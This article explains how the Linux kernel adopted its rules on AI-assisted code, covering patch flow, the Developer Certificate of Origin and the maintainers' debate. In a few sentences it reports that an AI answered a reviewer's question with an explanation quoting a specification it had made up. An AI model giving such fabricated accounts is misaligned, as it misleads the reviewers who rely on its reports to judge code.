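# The Linux kernel's policy on AI-assisted code contributions

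## How a change enters the Linux kernel, and what the AI policy says

The Linux kernel is the core program of the Linux operating system. It manages a computer's memory, processor time and devices, and runs on machines from pocket gadgets to supercomputers. Linus Torvalds started it in 1991 and still maintains the official version, called mainline, which companies that distribute Linux use as their base. Version 7.0, released in April 2026, was the first to include formal rules on code written with the help of artificial intelligence.

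Under those rules, people may use AI tools, but a person must review the result and take responsibility for it. An AI tool may not give the certification that every kernel contribution needs. The April rules also asked contributors to disclose AI use in a standard line at the end of each change's description. The project dropped that request in autumn 2026 and kept the rest. These rules add to the kernel's ordinary procedure for accepting code, which predates AI coding assistants and runs mostly by email.

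### One patch on its way to mainline

Developers call a proposed change a patch. It consists of lines to add or remove and a message explaining why. The AI policy entered the kernel as an ordinary patch. In mid-December 2025 the kernel developer Sasha Levin, in *[PATCH] README*, proposed adding 33 lines of guidance on AI tools to the introductory file at the top of the kernel's source code.

An author makes the change on a private copy of the source and records it with git, the program that most kernel developers use to track versions. *Submitting patches*, a page in the Linux kernel documentation, lists many steps to take before sending the change. Each patch should solve one problem, and the kernel must still build and run after each patch in a series. The script checkpatch.pl checks for coding style violations, and get_maintainer.pl lists the people and mailing lists responsible for the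 affected files. The author then emails the patch as plain text so that reviewers can quote any line and comment below it. A series usually opens with a cover letter, an email that introduces the patches to reviewers and does not become part of any commit message.

Reviewers comment on a patch by replying to it in public. The author has to answer the comments, usually by posting a new version. A patch can go through many rounds, but Levin's needed one. Jonathan Corbet (2025), who handled the patch because he maintains the kernel's documentation, replied in *Re* on 22 December. The next day Levin, in *[PATCH v2] docs*, sent a second version that put 59 lines into a new file, coding-assistants.rst, and left only a 12-line notice in the introductory file.

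Corbet accepted this version. Most parts of the kernel, such as networking and memory management, have a maintainer like him who collects patches in a separate copy of the source, called a tree. Another tree, linux-next, combines the maintainers' trees into a preview of the next release, where conflicts between different people's changes tend to show up.

Patches then wait for the merge window, the two weeks or so at the start of each release cycle when new work enters mainline. Maintainers ask Torvalds to pull in the patches they have collected. He pulled Corbet's documentation tree, which included the AI policy, on 10 February 2026, according to the *History log of /linux/Documentation/process/coding-assistants.rst*. When the window closes, Torvalds publishes the first release candidate, "-rc1", and after that he accepts little except fixes. He publishes a new candidate about once a week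 until he judges the kernel stable enough to release. The cycle takes two to three months. Torvalds (2026) announced the second candidate for version 7.4 in *Linux 7.4-rc2* on 8 November 2026. It followed the largest -rc1 ever, and he attributed much of the volume to fixes that AI had prompted.

Only Torvalds can merge code into mainline, but he cannot read all of it. In an older release, version 2.6.38, he picked 112 of more than 9,500 patches himself, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *How the development process works*. The rest reached him through maintainers, who may have pulled them from other maintainers. Developers call this the chain of trust. The volume has since grown, and version 7.3 had taken in 18,533 commits by its seventh release candidate, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026). At that volume,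 the system depends on each person in the chain having looked at what they pass along, and on someone at the start who can answer questions about the code.

### The commit message and its tags

Once a maintainer records a patch in the project's history, it becomes a commit, and its message stays with it permanently. The message on Levin's *docs* (2025), the commit that added the AI policy, has this shape:

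```
docs: add AI Coding Assistants documentation

(Three short paragraphs: what the patch adds, and why)

Link: (address of an article on LWN, a kernel news site)
Signed-off-by: Sasha Levin <email address>
Signed-off-by: Jonathan Corbet <email address>
```

The first line gives the part of the kernel that the patch touches and a summary. The explanation should make sense to someone who comes across it years later, perhaps while hunting for the source of a bug. The tags below it are standard lines, each with a label, a colon and a value. This patch has two sign-offs because Levin wrote it and Corbet passed it on to Torvalds. Sign-offs appear in the order in which people handled the patch, so they show the route it took.

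In the emailed patch, a line of three hyphens follows the tags. Authors can write notes to reviewers below that line, such as changes since the previous version, and git removes them when the maintainer applies the patch. Contributors can therefore put information either in the permanent commit message or in these temporary notes, and in 2026 developers had to decide where a note about AI use belonged.

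The tags that come up most often are these:

| Tag | What it records |
|---|---|
| Signed-off-by | A named person certifies the right to submit the patch or pass it on |
| Co-developed-by | A further author, whose own Signed-off-by must come directly after |
| Reviewed-by | A named person has examined the patch and considers it fit for the kernel |
| Acked-by | A person who did not handle the patch, often the maintainer of the affected code, approves of it |
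| Tested-by | A named person has tried the patch successfully |
| Reported-by | The person who found the bug |
| Fixes | The earlier commit that caused the problem |

### Sign-off, licence and coding assistants

The Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO) is a short statement about where a contribution comes from. A contributor who certifies it declares, in essence, that they wrote the patch or have the right to submit it under the open-source licence that applies to the file. They also accept that the project will indefinitely keep a public record of the contribution that includes their name.

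A contributor makes that declaration by adding a Signed-off-by line, which must carry a known identity because the kernel takes no anonymous contributions. Git adds the line if the author puts "-s" on the end of a command, so a program can produce it as easily as a person can. The AI policy is based on the certification that the line represents.

The kernel is licensed under the GNU General Public License, version 2, which allows anyone to use, change and share the code, on condition that whoever distributes a changed version also offers its source code under the same licence. "GPL-2.0-only" means version 2 and no later one, and the Linux kernel's *COPYING* file applies it to all contributions. Individual files may carry a different, compatible licence, such as the three-clause BSD licence. Contributors keep the copyright in what they write, so the kernel has thousands of owners, and the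 Linux kernel documentation's *Introduction* says any attempt to change its licence would almost certainly fail.

AI coding assistants are programs built on large language models, which are AI systems that produce text, including code, in response to text. Completion tools suggest the next few words or lines while a programmer types. Agents take an instruction in ordinary language, read the source, edit files, run compilers and tests, and continue until the task looks finished. GitHub Copilot began as a completion tool and now also works as an agent.

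The kernel's rules don't define a coding assistant. The closest they come is a set of examples in the Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* (the generated-content document, from here on), which accompanies the AI policy and covers tools of every kind. The guidelines exclude spelling corrections, identifier completion and common boilerplate. They apply to a new function from a chatbot, and to a file that an assistant generated and a person then cleaned up by hand. The test is whether a meaningful amount of the contribution came from a tool rather than from one of the people who signed off on it, regardless of the type of product.

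### The April 2026 text

The policy itself is *AI Coding Assistants*, the file that Levin's patch added to the Linux kernel documentation. The version that shipped with Linux 7.0 fits on a page. It first refers AI tools to the same instructions on process, coding style and patch submission that human contributors follow, then sets out specific rules.

All code must be compatible with GPL-2.0-only, and files must carry the standard short labels that identify their licence. AI agents "MUST NOT add Signed-off-by tags", because only humans can legally certify the DCO. The person who submits the patch must review all the AI-generated code, make sure it complies with the licensing requirements, add their own Signed-off-by, and take full responsibility for the contribution.

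The last part of the April text concerned disclosure. Contributions made with AI tools "should" include a tag in this form:

```
Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus coccinelle sparse
```

"Claude" is the AI tool and "claude-3-opus" the version of the model behind it. Contributors could also list Coccinelle and Sparse, older programs for analysing kernel code, if they had used them, but not everyday tools such as git and the compiler. The wording here, "should", was softer than the "MUST NOT" in the sign-off rule.

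The text mentions an AI product only in that sample tag. It has no list of approved assistants, and its rules apply to AI tools in general, including ones that did not exist when Levin wrote it. Developers read the rules that way from early on. On 2 March 2026, Thomas Hellström (2026), in *[RFC PATCH] checkpatch*, gave the example of a tag for GitHub Copilot running the model Claude Sonnet 4.6. The checkpatch.pl script had rejected the tag because it lacked an email address, and he proposed a fix to the script.

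Levin addressed a notice in the introductory file directly to language models, telling them to read the policy before contributing. He explained in his commit message that this would let coding assistants parse the rules and comply with them. This only works if the assistant opens the file. An agent working inside the kernel's source may well do so, but a chatbot that a developer consults in a browser probably won't. In that case, the policy relies on the developer to fulfill the four human duties.

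The generated-content document, which reached mainline in the same batch, asks human contributors to disclose in cover letters and commit messages which tools they used and for what. It lets each maintainer treat such a patch like any other, demand extra testing, or refuse it outright. The kernel's position is still more permissive than that of some other projects. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) contrasted it with Gentoo, a Linux distribution that banned AI-generated contributions in 2024, and with the operating system NetBSD, which admits them only with written approval from its core developers.

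### The dates, and the rules in force now

The kernel's AI rules had been in mainline since February 2026, and the text was more than three months old by the time press coverage began around 12 April, with the release of Linux 7.0. The coverage left a common impression that the project had written the rules in April.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Developers reach a consensus on AI tools at the Maintainers Summit, their yearly invitation-only meeting on questions of process |
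| 23 December 2025 | Levin posts the final patch |
| 10 February 2026 | Torvalds merges it into mainline |
| April 2026 | Linux 7.0 comes out with the policy; press coverage follows around 12 April |
| Summer 2026 | The tag shrinks to "Assisted-by: LLM" |
| October 2026 | The Maintainers Summit agrees to drop the tag requirement |
| By 5 November 2026 | The tag is gone from the coding-assistants document |

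The summer change came from the kernel developer Christian Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, who objected on 1 July that naming specific models gave software companies free advertising and gave reviewers little information. Reports from October differ on whether the AI tag requirement had already been removed. The news site LWN reported that the summit had agreed to remove it, in a passage that LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026) reproduces. On 15 October, Maya Posch (2026), in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, treated the removal as done. A day later, Linuxiac pointed out that it was still a proposal, which had strong support but which nobody had merged yet.

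It has since gone through. Patches now fall under the November 2026 version of the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants*, which has no section on Assisted-by. The licensing requirements, the ban on sign-offs by AI and the four duties of the human submitter are the same as in April. The November version also contains a procedure for assistants that find and fix bugs. Among other things, the assistant must try to demonstrate the bug before reporting it, state plainly whatever it could not build or test, and leave the sending to a person.

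The generated-content document remains in force, so contributors are still expected to be open about their tools. The October summit suggested putting this information in the cover letter.

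## How the kernel developers agreed on the policy

Sasha Levin and Dave Hansen drafted the kernel's rules on AI. Levin wanted instructions that AI assistants could follow, and his draft became the coding-assistants document. Hansen, a kernel developer at Intel, wrote down what the project expects of people who use tools of any kind, and his draft became the generated-content document. The debate around both began in June 2025, when a maintainer learned from a news article that an LLM had written a patch he had accepted.

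### The patch that started the debate

Levin described the patch in a talk at the Open Source Summit North America, which Corbet (2025) reported for LWN in *Supporting kernel development with large language models*. The patch had gone into Linux 6.15 under Levin's name, but an LLM had written all of it, including the commit message. Levin had reviewed and tested the code. He considered it a good example of the small, well-defined jobs that LLMs did well at that point, but he did not think anyone could ask one for a new device driver.

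The patch moved a table of trace events to a newer programming interface. The old code gave the table's size as 128 slots. The newer interface takes an exponent, so the LLM correctly wrote 7, since 2^7 = 128. It also correctly removed a later calculation that had become unnecessary. But it dropped the old code's `__read_mostly` marker, which groups data that the kernel often reads and rarely changes, although the newer interface has a variant that keeps it. A reader of the article noticed the omission the same day.

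The error was small because the marker affects only speed, and another reader thought the code might be better without it. But the commit message did not mention its removal, so the change looked accidental. Levin had missed it, even though he wrote the interface in question.

Steven Rostedt, the maintainer who had accepted the patch, commented below the article that he was only now learning where it came from. He had guessed that Levin used some analysis program. He said he would have reviewed the patch more closely if he had known about the LLM, because he had trusted it on the assumption that Levin did the work. Levin replied that people had been sending patches made with checkpatch.pl and Coccinelle for over a decade without a special tag. Rostedt answered that those people normally mention the tool in the commit message, and that when he uses Coccinelle he includes his script so that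 others can check it. He called the lost marker a red herring and said his complaint was that nobody had told him about the LLM.

Replying in January 2026 to Hansen, in *[PATCH] [v3] Documentation*, Rostedt traced the whole debate to this episode. He said it had led him and others on the Technical Advisory Board, a group of developers elected by the kernel community, to notice that the project had no written rule on disclosing tools, and that the idea of an AI policy came afterwards. But Lorenzo Stoakes, who maintains memory-management code, recalled that the debate had started with the patches Levin sent next.

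### The proposals of July 2025

The first proposal for a rule came on 24 July, when Gilbert (2025), in *[RFC PATCH] docs*, suggested that contributors disclose automatically generated code in the commit message. His tag, Generated-by, was meant for both Coccinelle and LLMs. Konstantin Ryabitsev doubted that it was needed, because kernel developers already accepted plenty of generated material, such as reformatted code and unit tests, without asking anyone to label it.

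Three days later, Levin (2025), in *[PATCH 0/4] Add agent coding assistant configuration to Linux kernel*, posted a series of four patches. The first added configuration files for seven AI products, among them Claude, GitHub Copilot and Cursor. Each product looks for instructions under its own file name, so Levin made all seven names point to one shared document. The other patches directed assistants to the kernel's existing documentation, spelled out style rules such as the 80-character limit on lines, and set legal requirements. Assistants had to identify themselves in a tag:

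```
Co-developed-by: Claude claude-opus-4-20250514
```

The Co-developed-by tag was an awkward choice because the co-author's sign-off must follow it, and Levin's rules did not let an AI tool sign off. Andrew Morton, a senior maintainer, was amused to find the tag on one of Levin's patches. David Hildenbrand then suggested a new tag such as Assisted-by, as did Ryabitsev, according to *On the use of LLM assistants for kernel development* (Corbet, 2025).

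Most of the objections were about how people would interpret the series, rather than about the tag. The morning after Levin posted it, Stoakes replied that the press would report it as "Linux kernel welcomes AI patches", whatever Levin intended. He argued that merging the series would amount to setting policy, and the kernel had no AI policy yet. He wanted the developers to write one and discuss it at the Maintainers Summit first. He also disliked including files for particular commercial products, because people might take them as an endorsement. Vlastimil Babka called the series premature for much the same reason, and feared that developers would assume the configuration files took care of everything.

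Levin answered that he was only trying to apply the existing policies to LLMs, not make a new one. As he read them, the kernel already accepted AI-generated contributions on the same terms as any others. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable kernel releases, thought it reasonable to discuss the subject at the summit and mentioned that Rostedt was already working on a policy document. Stoakes welcomed that and asked that AI-assisted patches go only to maintainers who had opted in.

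The developers could also have banned AI-written code. Hildenbrand pointed to QEMU, a program that emulates computers, whose developers had essentially done so. Kees Cook argued that a kernel ban would be "not useful, realistic, nor enforceable". Mark Brown expected people to use the tools without saying so whatever the rules were, which he saw as a reason to encourage honesty. If maintainers can't reliably detect AI use, a ban mostly punishes the people who admit to it. This argument was influential later.

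Developers also disagreed about where to disclose the use of AI tools. Ryabitsev wanted it in the cover letter, and Jakub Kicinski thought a permanent record was "just free advertising" for the tools. Others wanted the record in the patch itself. Cook thought this would help if someone had to find every patch that a particular tool had made, and Rostedt hoped it would reveal patterns in the bugs. Corbet judged in August that most developers leaned toward putting the record in the patch.

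The developers had not agreed on how much AI help should count. Gilbert described a range from an editor that completes words to an AI that writes a whole patch from a vague request. Cook replied that much actual use fell in between, and described two of his own patches. He had first pointed an LLM at the documentation for the kernel's unit tests and walked it through the code he wanted to test. The LLM then wrote the tests, ran them and adjusted them until they passed. Rostedt suggested that contributors should disclose AI use whenever it "creates any algorithm for you".

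### Hansen's draft and Torvalds's request

Rostedt was meant to write the board's document, but Hansen took it over. He posted the second version, *[PATCH] [v2] Documentation*, on 5 November 2025 and presented it as containing no new rules. The kernel already asked researchers, for example, to name the tools they used to find bugs. Hansen listed a new function written by a chatbot alongside a Coccinelle script and an automatic checkpatch.pl correction as examples of tool use. Contributors were to name their tools and, if a few prompts had produced most of the code, include those prompts. Maintainers could treat the resulting patch normally, refuse it, give it lower priority than human-written work, or suggest a better prompt.

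Some of the people who had argued about AI all summer did not see the draft until LWN mentioned it. Babka then forwarded it to two more mailing lists, writing that nobody reads the main one any more. Stoakes felt that the board had shut the community out. He also found it odd to publish a draft weeks before the summit where attendees were supposed to discuss the question.

In a November message quoted by Brown (2027) in *Zack's Kernel News*, Torvalds wrote that the rule "should not aim to treat AI as anything special at all" and should just be about tooling. He granted that AI might make the result "potentially much more subtle", but he didn't consider the issue new. He also called AI "just another tool", one that would change society and was making some people a lot of money.

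Hansen's revisions moved in that direction. He had already replaced commercial product names with generic ones at Corbet's request. He also removed his November introduction's description of the "shiny new AI tools" as impressive. The January draft still exempted "AI tooling that helps with menial tasks", but the adopted text has only "tooling" there. The term "AI" remains in a few of the examples.

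### The Maintainers Summit in Tokyo

The summit took place in Tokyo in December 2025. Stoakes and Jiri Kosina had proposed AI tools as a topic that summer, almost as soon as the organisers asked for ideas. LWN published its account as *Toward a policy for machine-learning tools in kernel development*, which LWN's *Leading items* (2025) lists among its reports from the meeting.

The maintainers agreed on four points:

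- A human is accountable for every patch, whether or not an LLM helped to write it.
- The kernel does not want purely machine-generated patches, with no human involvement.
- Each maintainer decides whether to accept AI-assisted work.
- Contributors should disclose their use of AI tools in some way.

Under the second point, an LLM could write an entire patch as long as a human was involved. An LLM wrote every line of Levin's hash-table patch, for example, but Levin chose the task, reviewed the result and tested it. The agreement did rule out patches that nobody had looked at.

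The fourth point also did not settle the summer's argument over tags and cover letters, since "in some way" covers both. The third point did less for maintainers than the opt-in that Stoakes had asked for. An opt-in would have kept AI-assisted patches out of any part of the kernel whose maintainer had not agreed to them. Under the third point, contributors can send them to any part of the kernel, and maintainers who don't want them have to use their discretion to reject them, which takes the time that Stoakes was worried about. Rostedt also suggested that LLM output might carry legal risks that other tools do not.

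### From the README to a separate file

Levin turned the summit's consensus into a patch within days. His first version, dated 13 December, put the rules in the README, the introductory file. He dropped the seven configuration files from July and replaced the Co-developed-by tag with Assisted-by, the name Hildenbrand and Ryabitsev had suggested.

Corbet's only objection was that he expected the material for AI tools to grow until it dominated a file intended for humans, and he said he wouldn't insist on the point. At his suggestion, Levin moved the material to a separate file on 23 December and left a notice in the README that begins with "CRITICAL".

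The note that Levin attached for reviewers lists just one change, the move to a new file. In fact he had also rewritten much of the text:

| | First version, 13 December | Second version, 23 December |
|---|---|---|
| Place | A section of the README | A separate file, with a notice in the README |
| Kernel's normal process | AI assistants and developers using them "must" follow it | AI tools "should" follow it |
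| Licence | Contributions must comply with GPL-2.0-only licensing | Code must be compatible with GPL-2.0-only |
| Duties of the human | Certify the DCO by signing off | Also review all AI-generated code, ensure licence compliance and take full responsibility |
| Assisted-by tag | Format only | Format, a reason for having it, and an example naming Claude |

The row on human duties matters most because the added duties turn the summit's first point into a rule. Corbet had not asked for them, and nobody in the thread commented on them.

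Levin justified the tag by writing that attribution "helps track the evolving role of AI in the development process", which is a reason to collect statistics. Rostedt's reason in June had been that a maintainer reviews a patch differently when he knows where it came from. A tag can serve both purposes, but only collecting statistics requires a permanent record.

Corbet liked the second version and announced that he would apply it if nobody screamed. About two weeks later he reported that nobody had.

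### Stoakes and Torvalds, January 2026

Hansen's milder document met much more resistance. He posted a revised draft on 6 January 2026 that eight reviewers already supported. The next day Stoakes objected that it missed the main danger, which was that anyone could now produce a complete patch series with little or no knowledge of the kernel, while the number of people able to review it stayed the same. He asked for a plain statement that maintainers could reject suspected AI "slop" out of hand. Later in the thread, Dan Carpenter defined slop as patches produced in greater quantity than their sender has time to check.

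Hansen's draft already mentioned outright rejection, but Stoakes didn't think this described how the kernel really works. In his view, developers expect a technical reason when a maintainer rejects a series. The maintainer has to read the series to find one, and by then the reviewing time is already lost. Rostedt disagreed and wrote that he rejects patches outright all the time. His example was a batch of unnecessary style corrections, which a maintainer can recognise at a glance, while Stoakes was thinking of long, original-looking series that take hours to judge.

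Stoakes added that treating LLMs as just another tool was "a silly position". Torvalds replied within hours that Stoakes's own position was the silly one. He saw no point in discussing slop in the documentation, because "the AI slop people aren't going to document their patches as such". He argued that documentation is for people who act in good faith, and that anything else is posturing. He also didn't want a kernel document to take sides between people who expect AI to be a disaster and people who expect it to revolutionise software engineering.

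Stoakes wanted a document he could cite when turning down a patch series, and he wanted the press not to report that the kernel now welcomed AI patches. He said he had not claimed that the document would stop slop. Torvalds's argument doesn't really count against having a rule to cite, because a maintainer can point a sender to it whether or not the sender labelled the patch.

Carpenter then described a group the exchange had left out. The people who sent the AI slop he had seen meant no harm. They had noticed a "TODO" comment in a source file and thought an AI could deal with it. The result compiled, the formatting was correct and the commit message sounded confident, so they sent it. Carpenter thought such people needed an explicit warning, but Rostedt replied that they were the ones who would never read the document. Much of the disagreement depends on whether they would read it, and nobody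 offered evidence either way. Laurent Pinchart thought the main value of a warning was to show maintainers that the project would back them.

Dan Williams asked whether the project really wanted its maintainers to hunt for slop, and what would happen when an accusation turned out to be false. Stoakes agreed that nobody wanted a witch hunt and said he meant only very clear cases.

After a conversation with Hansen in a chat channel, Stoakes sent a short addition to the draft. Agreeing on the wording took four days. Levin asked at what point a mistake becomes slop. James Bottomley proposed dropping the word "slop", since slang dates quickly and the term gave the reader nothing to act on. Matthew Wilcox pointed out that Merriam-Webster had just made it word of the year. Bottomley replied that few people under 30 would know what "chad", the 2000 word of the year, had meant. Stoakes gave the word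 up. Hansen objected to the phrase about series that a tool generates "entirely automatically", because a sender who had changed one line could claim an exemption. Jens Axboe asked for a direct instruction not to send code that the sender can't explain.

Under the version they settled on, contributors should expect extra scrutiny in proportion to how much of the work a tool generated. They must submit only work they understand and can defend. Otherwise, maintainers are "entitled to reject your series without detailed review". Rostedt liked this version because it applied equally well to checkpatch.pl and Coccinelle. On 12 January, Hansen (2026), in *[PATCH] [v5] Documentation*, posted the next version of the document.

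### Is AI just another tool?

Torvalds's view is easy to defend on the question of blame. Careless patches and machine-made patches both existed long before LLMs, and kernel developers have held the sender responsible for both. Levin made a related comparison in his June talk, describing LLMs as the next generation of compilers, the programs that translate source code into instructions for the processor. Programmers once wrote those instructions by hand, and some sneered at higher-level languages before nearly everyone adopted them.

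The comparison with a compiler works less well for review. A compiler follows fixed rules, so kernel reviewers read the source code and rarely look at the compiler's output. When an LLM writes a patch, its output is source code, and reviewers have to read all of it. Levin said in the same talk that LLMs are probabilistic, which means the same request can produce different code each time. Coccinelle is a closer parallel because it also edits source code, but a reviewer who has the Coccinelle script can run it again and compare the results. Hansen's document asks for prompts for a similar reason, and they help a reviewer understand what the author wanted, but they don't allow the same check.

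The critics worried mainly about volume. Writing a bad patch series used to take time, which limited how many one person could send. Stoakes conceded that LLMs only make an existing problem larger, but he thought the increase was enough to matter. In memory management, patches went in unless a reviewer objected, so if too many arrived, code that no one had read could enter the kernel. Andrew Lunn, who reviews networking patches, replied that he already gets many patches from people without expertise. He turns down all but one from each author and uses that one to teach. This is a good method, but it takes time for every new author, so it would stop working if there were too many of them.

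Rostedt asked whether any of this had happened yet. Kroah-Hartman had written in July 2025 that slop was already arriving and increasing every week, and Stoakes had also noticed more of it, but neither gave figures. Volume has certainly grown since then, as shown by the AI-prompted fixes in the record first release candidate for version 7.4. Maintainers had accepted those patches, so they are evidence that AI raises the workload, but not that the extra work is worthless. Morton had anticipated this in January 2026. He had not yet seen an LLM produce a useful kernel change, but he thought AI was becoming good at finding bugs, and he asked the others not to write anything that would discourage AI-generated bug reports.

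Another difference is that someone who copies a function from another project knows where it came from, while someone who takes it from an LLM usually doesn't. Pinchart wanted tags partly so that developers could find the affected patches if a copyright problem came up. Levin answered that the submitter vouches for the code by signing off, as with any other patch.

LLM code also tends to look right when it is wrong. One reader of the June article argued that reviewers have learned from experience which mistakes people make, and that LLMs make different ones, such as a professional-looking patch that calls functions which do not exist. Levin's position was that humans are often wrong too, which is true but doesn't address the reader's point about what reviewers look for. The hash-table patch supports that point, since Rostedt assumed that Levin would not have dropped the marker without saying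 so. In January, Julia Lawall, who develops Coccinelle, raised a similar issue. Maintainers can usually recognise a patch that came from one of the older tools, and they know that tool's habits, so she asked whether the same would be true of AI. Michael Tsirkin replied that the real trouble is people who think a tool's complaint is reason enough for a patch, but her question stayed open.

Finally, some authors do not understand what they send. Theodore Ts'o pointed out that this is an old problem. People search the source for a function with a bad reputation, replace it everywhere, and send patches that sometimes do not compile. Kernel developers traditionally respond by asking the author a question, and Al Viro insisted that for any patch "there must be somebody able to handle active questioning". Hildenbrand had feared in the summer that contributors would pass his questions on to the LLM,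 and by January this had happened to Carpenter. When Carpenter asked a submitter how he knew that a claim was true, the next version came with a long explanation that quoted a specification the AI had made up.

This seems to me the strongest point against the "just a tool" view. If checkpatch.pl produces a bad patch, it can't answer a reviewer's questions about it.

 Stoakes thought that an LLM's explanation would be easy to spot, but that becomes less likely as the models improve.

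Some supporters of the "just a tool" wording did not believe it as a general claim. Rostedt wrote that he doesn't think AI is just another tool, "but in this document it is". He wanted people who send Coccinelle patches to feel that the rules apply to them too. Bottomley defended the wording as a starting point. The project would treat AI like any other tool and change course if it caused more trouble than it solved. Hansen thought the existing rules were working for now but accepted that this could change any day. Read this way, the phrase is a decision about how to write the rules, and most of the critics' objections don't refute it.

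### What each side got

As Torvalds wanted, the generated-content document covers tools of every kind, does not use the word "slop", and does not mention AI in its title. The commit that added it to the kernel source repeats Hansen's assurance that it contains no fundamentally new rules. The document also includes the right to reject a patch series without detailed review, which Stoakes had wanted and considered new, although that right applies to the output of any tool.

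The coding-assistants document, by contrast, is specifically about AI, yet Torvalds merged it. The ban on sign-offs is easy to reconcile with his view, since no tool can certify the DCO and the document only states this explicitly for a tool that might otherwise add one. The tag in the April 2026 version is harder to reconcile, because it was meant for AI and only allowed older tools to be listed too.

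Both documents include two of the summit's four points, human accountability and disclosure, and Hansen's also includes maintainers' discretion. Neither bans purely machine-generated patches outright, but the sign-off rule has much the same effect, because every patch needs a sign-off and only a person may give one. A sign-off doesn't show whether that person read the code first.

Linux 7.0 shipped with both documents in April 2026, and headlines such as the one in It's FOSS were much as Stoakes had predicted the previous July. The two documents still did not refer to each other, so a contributor could read one and miss the other. On 2 July 2026, Stoakes (2026), in *[PATCH] docs*, sent a patch to link them.

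## Why only a person can add Signed-off-by

The ban on AI sign-offs caused little argument. When Levin posted an early version of the policy in July 2025, Cook called the licensing rules redundant because they already applied to everyone, but he accepted the ban because it was "unique to Agents".

That early version was narrower. Levin (2025), in *[PATCH 4/4] agents*, told coding assistants not to add a sign-off "pointing to themselves" and said that only the human user should add the user's own tag. Under the adopted text, AI agents "MUST NOT" add Signed-off-by tags, which also rules out a sign-off in the user's name. The wording has not changed since April 2026. The bug-fixing procedure in the Linux kernel documentation also has the assistant commit its fix without a sign-off.

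### The lawsuit behind the tag

The sign-off came out of a legal dispute about the origin of the kernel's code. In March 2003 The SCO Group, which sold a version of the Unix operating system, sued IBM. SCO claimed that Linux could not have become a serious product so quickly without taking Unix code. *The SCO lawsuit, 20 years later* (Corbet, 2023) recounts that SCO first asked for $1 billion and later for $5 billion. SCO also sued companies that used Linux and suggested that users pay a licence fee of $1,399 per processor.

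The case failed over the following years. SCO had alleged that large amounts of code had been copied, but it found only a snippet in the part of the kernel that supported one type of processor, and the developers had already removed it. SCO also turned out not to own the Unix copyrights it was suing over.

Still, the developers had found it tedious to show where their code came from. Torvalds (2004), in *[RFD] Explicitly documenting patch submission*, wrote that they had to search mailing list archives from 1992. For one file, the clearest evidence that the work was original was the "horrible bugs" in its first version. So that developers wouldn't face the same trouble in another ten years, he proposed that everyone who handled a patch add a Signed-off-by line, and he included a first draft of the DCO.

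He posted the proposal on 23 May 2004 after discussing the certificate with other developers. The next day OSDL, an industry consortium that supported Linux development, announced that Torvalds and Morton had adopted it (OSDL 2004).

The lawyer Kyle Mitchell points out in *The Developer Certificate of Origin is Not a Contributor License Agreement* (2021) that SCO accused contributors of having no right to contribute the code at all, rather than of choosing the wrong licence. Each contributor therefore uses the DCO to state that they have that right.

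### The four clauses

| Clause | What the signer asserts | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | I created all or part of this, and I have the right to submit it under the licence stated in the file | A developer writes a new driver |
| (b) | This builds on earlier work that, as far as I know, has a suitable open-source licence, and that licence lets me submit it with changes | A developer adapts a function from another open-source project |
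| (c) | Someone who certified (a), (b) or (c) gave this directly to me, and I have not changed it | A maintainer passes on another person's patch |
| (d) | I understand that the contribution is public, and that the project may keep and redistribute the record of it, including my personal details | Every contribution |

The Linux Foundation's *Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO)* requires the signer to be able to assert (a), (b) or (c), but not to say which. Clause (d) applies in every case. It was not in the 2004 draft and was added in version 1.1, the current version. It addresses concerns like the one in Linux Today's *Clarifying the Developer's Certificate of Origin*, that archiving someone's email address in a sign-off might break British data protection law.

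Only clause (b) contains the words "to the best of my knowledge", which allow for a developer being honestly mistaken about the licence of borrowed code. Clause (a) makes no such allowance, presumably because people know what they wrote themselves. Who may sign is a separate question from whether either clause can be true of a model's output.

Clause (c) covers only patches that the signer has not modified. A maintainer who edits a patch before passing it on has to certify the edited version under clause (a) or (b).

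### What a sign-off leaves out

A sign-off does not transfer copyright. Some projects ask for a transfer, including parts of GNU, a large collection of free software. Collin, who contributes to several GNU projects, prefers that system because it makes people consider whether their employer owns their work. He notes that some GNU projects now accept a DCO sign-off instead. Other projects use a contributor licence agreement, in which contributors keep their copyright but give the project broad permission to use the code. The DCO doesn't grant that broad permission either. Permission to use the code comes from the file's licence, and the sign-off certifies that the contributor was entitled to give it.

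A sign-off is also not a claim of authorship. A reader of LWN's June 2025 article wrote that the tag implies "both authorship and responsibility". Pinchart (2025) replied in *What about trust?* that this was not quite right, since the signer may only have the right to pass the patch on. Git records the author separately. By convention, the first sign-off belongs to the main author, which probably explains the confusion.

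A sign-off also doesn't guarantee that the code works, since none of the DCO's four clauses covers quality. Even the Reviewed-by tag, which does express a judgement of quality, carries no warranty from the reviewer, according to the Linux kernel documentation. The AI policy, not the DCO, requires contributors to review AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it. Someone who signs off on an AI-generated patch without reading it may therefore break the policy even if everything they certified under the DCO is true.

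### Is a sign-off legally binding?

Under the AI policy, only humans can "legally certify" the DCO. However, it is only partly accurate to call a sign-off legally binding.

The DCO is a one-way statement by the contributor, and the Linux Foundation says it is not a contract. It does not oblige the signer to maintain the code, answer email or pay anyone's legal costs.

A false statement could still have legal consequences. Mitchell says that contributors who sign the Apache Software Foundation's licence agreement might be legally responsible if they wrongly claim the right to license their work, and he sees the DCO's wording as serving the same purpose. But the DCO, unlike the Apache document, is not an agreement, and Mitchell leaves open what legal effect the Signed-off-by line has. That effect probably depends on the country, what the signer knew, and whether anyone lost money by relying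 on the statement.

The sign-off is most clearly useful as evidence. Mitchell asks how a project would answer a lawyer who claimed that some of its code belonged to a client. The kernel developers can point to the commit, the people who handled it and what each of them certified. They had no such record when SCO sued. For this purpose, whether a real person made the certification matters more than whether a court would enforce it.

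### Why an AI model can't certify the DCO

Clauses (a) and (b) both require the signer to have the right to submit the code. An AI model is not a legal person, so it can't hold that right. If a model signed off under either clause, the statement would be false even if the code were flawless and raised no copyright problem.

The model also has no copyright to license. Red Hat's *AI-assisted development and open source* notes that copyright law does not consider AI systems to be authors. Any rights in the output belong to someone else, such as the user who shaped it or a programmer whose code the model reproduced.

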